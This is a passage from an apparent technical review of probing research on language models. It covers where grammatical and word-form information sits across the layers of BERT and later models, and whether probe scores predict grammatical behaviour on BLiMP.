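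Encouraging the pattern did not improve the BLiMP score and did much more damage elsewhere, so attention that looks more grammatical to a linguist does not necessarily make the model better. Suppressing the pattern very briefly helped a little at first, apparently because it gave BERT time to learn other useful patterns, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When suppression lasted much longer, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never happened.

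Among the normally trained models, those whose attention matched grammar better were not better at grammatical tasks. So this attention pattern can matter during training, even though its strength does not predict which finished model does best on those tasks.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether models with more accurate parse trees in their vectors are better at grammar. They tested 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion weights, including BERT's close relatives RoBERTa and ELECTRA but not BERT itself. They trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the vectors, and a probe that picks out each word's parent. They compared the probes' scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs.

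None of the probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. A model that scored 10 points higher on the structural probe was on average 1.3 points better on BLiMP (p = 0.117). The variant gave almost the same result (p = 0.157), and the parent probe showed no relationship (p = 0.998).

A result that is not significant does not prove there is no relationship. A rough calculation from the structural probe's figures suggests that models scoring 10 points higher on the probe would, on average, score anywhere from slightly lower to about 3 points higher on BLiMP. Many of the 32 models also belong to the same families, such as GPT-2 and Llama, so they provide less evidence than 32 independent models would. Still, the probe scores explained only about 5% of the variation between models, so they are a poor guide to grammatical ability either way.

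The researchers also tested BLiMP's 13 types of grammatical phenomenon separately. They found a significant relationship only for agreement between a reflexive and its antecedent, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" rather than "herself". It appeared with the structural probe (p = 0.019) and its variant (p = 0.002), but not with the parent probe.

A control probe casts doubt on this exception. It used the models' vectors to predict the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech, a task that doesn't require sentence structure. Its scores still predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, such as "the forgotten letter" rather than "the forgot letter" (p = 0.009). A probe can therefore predict one type of grammatical behaviour without measuring grammar. But the control does not directly explain the reflexive result, because the structural probe's relationship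 with reflexives remained significant when the regression included both probes.

Many links in a tree do not matter for a particular minimal pair. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the important link is between "prints" and "aggravate", since it shows why "aggravates" would be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues checked such critical links in four difficult sets. In three of them, the probe on the link and the model on the pair were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, which is about what we would expect if the two were unrelated. For example, if the probe found the link in 60% of sentences and the model chose correctly in 70%, they would match 54% of the time by chance.

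One possible explanation is that the probes miss the encoding that the models use, as Lasri and colleagues' shared probe did for number. The choice of grammar adds to the problem, because Universal Dependencies links the subject to the main verb even when an auxiliary agrees with the subject. In "the plays have alarmed her", the link goes from "plays" to "alarmed", but the model is tested on the choice between "have" and "has". Agarwal and colleagues included such sentences in the overall scores but left them out of the test of critical links, which reduced the two agreement sets from 1,000 pairs to 236 and 345.

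BLiMP may also be too coarse. Graichen and colleagues point out that it covers only grammar that fits into minimal pairs, and that its averages combine cases of very different difficulty. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the relationship was no clearer for single sentences. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the sentences they judged correctly.

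The models also may not need a full tree to make these choices. To choose "themselves", a model needs to find "girls" and detect that it is plural, which it could do by matching number without encoding the other links. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since BERT still chose correctly in two thirds of the pairs after training that suppressed grammatical attention. This explanation and a mismatch between probe and encoding are both more convincing than the explanation that the test is coarse, and both could be true of the same model.

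Agarwal and colleagues did not change anything inside the models, so their results do not show that the trees are unused. Every model's tree could be accurate enough for these sentences, in which case small differences in probe scores would not matter. A more direct test is to change the tree that a probe reads and see whether the model's choice changes too. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Tucker, Qian and Levy in which such edits changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models and probes.

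## Whether the layer pattern holds in later models

Most of the evidence about layers comes from BERT and its close relatives. Newer models are usually much larger, learn from up to a thousand times as much text, and mostly predict the next word instead of a hidden one. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, to find which layers hold information about words.

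### Word forms in 25 models

The probes predicted each word's dictionary form, which is the same for "walk" and "walked", and its inflection, such as the past tense in "walked" and "jumped". At every layer, the researchers trained a linear probe and a probe with a small hidden layer on the vector of each word's last piece. They used sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They tested BERT only in English, and tested six models in each of the other languages.

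In English, the linear probe identified a word's inflection about 90% to 98% of the time at every layer of every model. It identified the dictionary form well in the lowest layers but less well higher up, and the drop was sharpest in encoders. Accuracy fell from 86% to 51% in BERT-base and from 91% to 31% in DeBERTa, a later encoder, but only from 86% to 75% in Llama.

Size may explain part of this difference. The smallest GPT-2 is a left-to-right model with 12 layers and about as many weights as BERT-base, and its accuracy fell almost as far, from 84% to 53%.

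Li and Subramani also trained the same probes on random labels, one for each written word, to measure selectivity. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy in percent and its selectivity in percentage points.

| Model and depth | Inflection, real | Random | Selectivity | Dictionary form, real | Random | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, bottom | 93.4 | 58.6 | 34.8 | 85.8 | 76.4 | 9.4 |
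| BERT-base, halfway | 97.7 | 42.1 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 53.1 | 13.4 |
| BERT-base, top | 95.1 | 34.2 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 40.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama, bottom | 91.2 | 87.1 | 4.1 | 86.4 | 86.7 | −0.3 |
| Llama, halfway | 97.4 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 79.6 | 65.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama, top | 96.2 | 46.5 | 49.7 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 11.7 |

When predicting a word's dictionary form, the probe did nearly as well on random labels as on real ones. Its high accuracy in the lowest layers therefore shows mainly that it can recognise each written word and memorise the answer. It is not good evidence that the vectors group "walk" with "walked". In BERT-base, accuracy fell by 35.1 points on the real labels and 35.8 on the random ones from the lowest layer to the highest. The probe becomes less able to identify the written word in higher layers, while selectivity, the small gap between the two accuracies, hardly changes.

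The same fading affects the results for inflection. Selectivity was mostly between 40 and 60 points, but it was lower in the lowest layers of the English models. It rose in BERT-base almost entirely because accuracy on the random labels fell, while accuracy on the real ones went up by only 1.7 points. The probe had less opportunity to rely on recognising the word in the upper layers, but inflection did not become much clearer there.

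Near-zero selectivity does not prove that the models ignore dictionary forms. Chinese words hardly change, so almost every dictionary form has a single written form. Giving each written word a random label then does little more than rename the classes, so selectivity is bound to be close to zero, as it was at every depth. The control is more informative for Russian, where words have many forms. Selectivity there reached 22 points in the larger Qwen2.5 model, so the vectors seem to group the forms of a word to some extent.

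Identifying a word's dictionary form is also harder than identifying its inflection. A probe has to choose among far more dictionary forms than inflections, and rare words caused most of the errors. Li and Subramani acknowledge that this could explain part of the gap.

### Changes during training

Li and Subramani repeated the probes on copies of two left-to-right models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, saved at different points in training. Accuracy on inflection was high in the earliest copies and improved only slightly. The first Pythia copy had trained for only one step and its weights were still practically random, so its accuracy must come mostly from recognising words. Selectivity is more informative, and for inflection it rose quickly and then stayed near its final value.

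Accuracy on the dictionary form, by contrast, was highest early in training and declined as training continued, especially in the upper layers, while its selectivity slowly increased. This resembles Zhang and Bowman's result for LSTMs, in which training replaced details about individual words with something closer to grammatical categories. It also suggests that the loss of word identity towards the top layers is learned, since it grows with training.

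### What 337 articles on grammar report

Graichen and colleagues reviewed how well such findings hold across the literature. They searched Google Scholar and followed references from six earlier reviews, finding 636 candidate articles. They kept 337 that tested grammatical knowledge in transformers, with a cut-off at the end of July 2025, and entered 3,074 results in a database.

The literature is large but narrow. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants. Of the articles, 69% tested only English, and 13% compared models that read in both directions with left-to-right ones. Many of the probing studies that favour the middle layers therefore probably measured the same few models. Researchers also define "middle" and "upper" layers differently.

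Publication bias could have inflated the 85% success rate that Graichen and colleagues found among studies that used probes. Suppose 60 of 100 experiments succeed, and researchers publish all the successes but only 10 of the 40 failures. Then 60 of the 70 published experiments, or 86%, are successes. Nobody knows how many real failures went unpublished, so researchers cannot use this arithmetic to correct the 85%.

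Probes succeeded at similar rates across grammatical phenomena, but the models' accuracy on BLiMP varied. Median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as the rules for what a pronoun can refer to. The scoring may partly explain the mismatch. Graichen and colleagues recorded each probing study as a success, a failure or mixed, so a probe with 70% accuracy and one with 95% could both count as successes.

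The other reason is that a probe can find information that a model does not use in its answers. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested this in seven models and three languages. They used the same sentences and the same two-way choice for three measurements: the model's answer, what its own word predictor could recover from its vectors, and what a trained probe could recover from them. The sentences were about who performs an action, as in "Janet promised Mary to leave", where Janet is the one leaving although "Mary" is nearer the verb.

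Overall, probes recovered at least as much as the word predictor, which did at least as well as the model's answers. In models with further training to follow instructions, the word predictor recovered the answer about ten layers later than a probe did. Some gap is expected because probes train on the correct answers. But the gap was largest in sentences like the one about Janet, where choosing the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. This suggests that the models sometimes choose the nearest noun even when their vectors contain the right answer.

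### The best layer for downstream tasks

Linguistic probes do not show which layer is most useful in practice. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. The models included BERT, the left-to-right transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text without attention. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

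The best layer also depends on how researchers turn word vectors into one vector for a text. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models on 13 datasets. The best layer was in the first third of the network in 61% of runs when they averaged all the word vectors, and in the last third in 67% of runs when they used only the start marker's vector. The marker has no meaning of its own and has to collect information from the words through attention, which takes several layers, whereas an average includes the words directly.

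In Batra and colleagues' tests on encoders, the best layer beat the last layer by 3.0 points on average, and the last layer was the best in only 24% of cases. Finding the best layer normally takes labelled data, but they devised a score that chooses a layer without labels, from the shape of its vectors. Using this score recovered 1.2 of the 3.0 points.

All these comparisons use one set of vectors per layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the choice of vectors within a layer can matter more than the choice of layer. The study tested nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion weights, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages.

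In these models, each layer adds the output of attention to a running sum, makes a rescaled copy of the sum for the feed-forward network, and then adds that network's output to the sum. Researchers usually probe the running sum at the end of the layer. Probing it 60% of the way up the model instead of in the last layer changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. Probing the rescaled copy at the same depth improved accuracy in all nine models, by 2.0 to 3.5 points and by 2.4 on average.

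Odonnat and colleagues chose both the rescaled copy and the 60% mark after seeing results from the same models and tasks, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. The best depth varied from about 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3 to about 70% in Qwen3. But a lucky choice of depth would not easily explain the consistent difference between the two kinds of vector.

This result does not directly apply to BERT, which rescales the running sum itself after each addition. Researchers who probed BERT's layers were therefore using rescaled vectors. If those vectors are compared with the running sum of a newer model, the comparison reflects the difference in design as well as any difference in what the layers have learned.

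### How the training objective shifts the profile

Skean and colleagues attribute much of the difference between BERT and later models to the training objective. They measured how widely the word vectors of one text spread over different directions, using the entropy

S = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

where p_i is the share of the spread along direction i. If four directions have equal shares, S is 1.39. If one of them has 97% and the others 1% each, S is only 0.17.

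Entropy stayed high throughout BERT but dipped sharply in the middle of Pythia, close to the layers that did best on downstream tasks. Skean and colleagues suggest that BERT has little need to discard information because it has access to the whole text at once, while a left-to-right model filters out details halfway through. They found a similar contrast in image models: AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had the same dip and did best in its middle layers, while four models with other training methods kept improving up to the last layer.

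Next-word prediction cannot be the whole explanation. Li and Subramani measured the spread of word vectors in a related way and found a sharp collapse in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. Llama, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 also predict the next word, but their vectors compressed gradually, as BERT's did. The collapse coincided with a few extremely large numbers in the vectors, which reached about 8,000 in the smaller Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama. A few such numbers can dominate any measure of spread, even if the rest of the vector still contains plenty of information. Probes could still detect inflection in the collapsed layers.

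A better test changes only the objective. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports such a test, comparing a next-word model with a diffusion model, which learns to restore a whole text from a corrupted version. The diffusion objective made the early layers redundant, with very similar vectors from one layer to the next. In next-word models, the later layers are usually more redundant. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) also found redundant early layers in models trained by diffusion from the start, along with less emphasis on the most recent words.

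The training objective can therefore change which layers contribute most. Diffusion training resembles BERT's in that the model restores missing text using context from both sides, but BERT's early layers do not seem redundant, since they brought the largest gains on most of the edge-probing tasks.

A model has to use context to separate the meanings of "current" in "electric current" and "current account". *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study found information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of the 32 in Llama 2, while later layers are typically more informative in encoders. It also describes a 2026 experiment in which the vectors for two senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers of three left-to-right models and moved closer again towards the top. This would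 make sense if the last layers mainly serve to predict the next word, which may be the same for both senses.

### Which of BERT's patterns recur

The most general pattern is that the last layer is rarely the most useful one, for linguistic properties or for other tasks. Probes also tend to recover grammar well before the top layer. When Agarwal and colleagues trained probes to find each word's parent in the dependency tree, the best layer was in the first half of the network for most of the models they tested. This is somewhat earlier than the structural probe's best layers in BERT, so "the middle layers" is only a rough guide to where grammar is easiest to recover in a new model.

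Word identity also fades in left-to-right models, though less in the largest ones. Inflection stays readable in all of them, but this is a fairly easy test because an ending such as "-ed" often gives the answer before the model uses any context.

Later models do not repeat BERT's exact layer profile, and knowing whether a model is an encoder or a left-to-right model is not enough to predict its profile. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that information about word meaning was spread broadly over the layers of RoBERTa-large, an encoder, but peaked sharply in the middle of Qwen3-32B, a left-to-right model. However, some other encoders had clear peaks, and some other left-to-right models had flat profiles.

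Some of BERT's reported pattern may also come from the use of its start marker. Jawahar and colleagues used that marker's vector for all ten of their sentence tasks, and Batra and colleagues found that results from start markers usually favour late layers. Averaging the word vectors instead might have placed some of the tested properties in lower layers of BERT.

The order of tasks in the original pipeline claim remains largely untested in newer models. Li and Subramani probed properties of single words, and the studies of downstream tasks measured how useful vectors for whole texts were. Neither kind of experiment can show whether semantic roles or coreference become readable in later layers than parts of speech do. A direct test would repeat the eight edge-probing tasks on models with different objectives but the same size and training text, using the same kind of vector from each.
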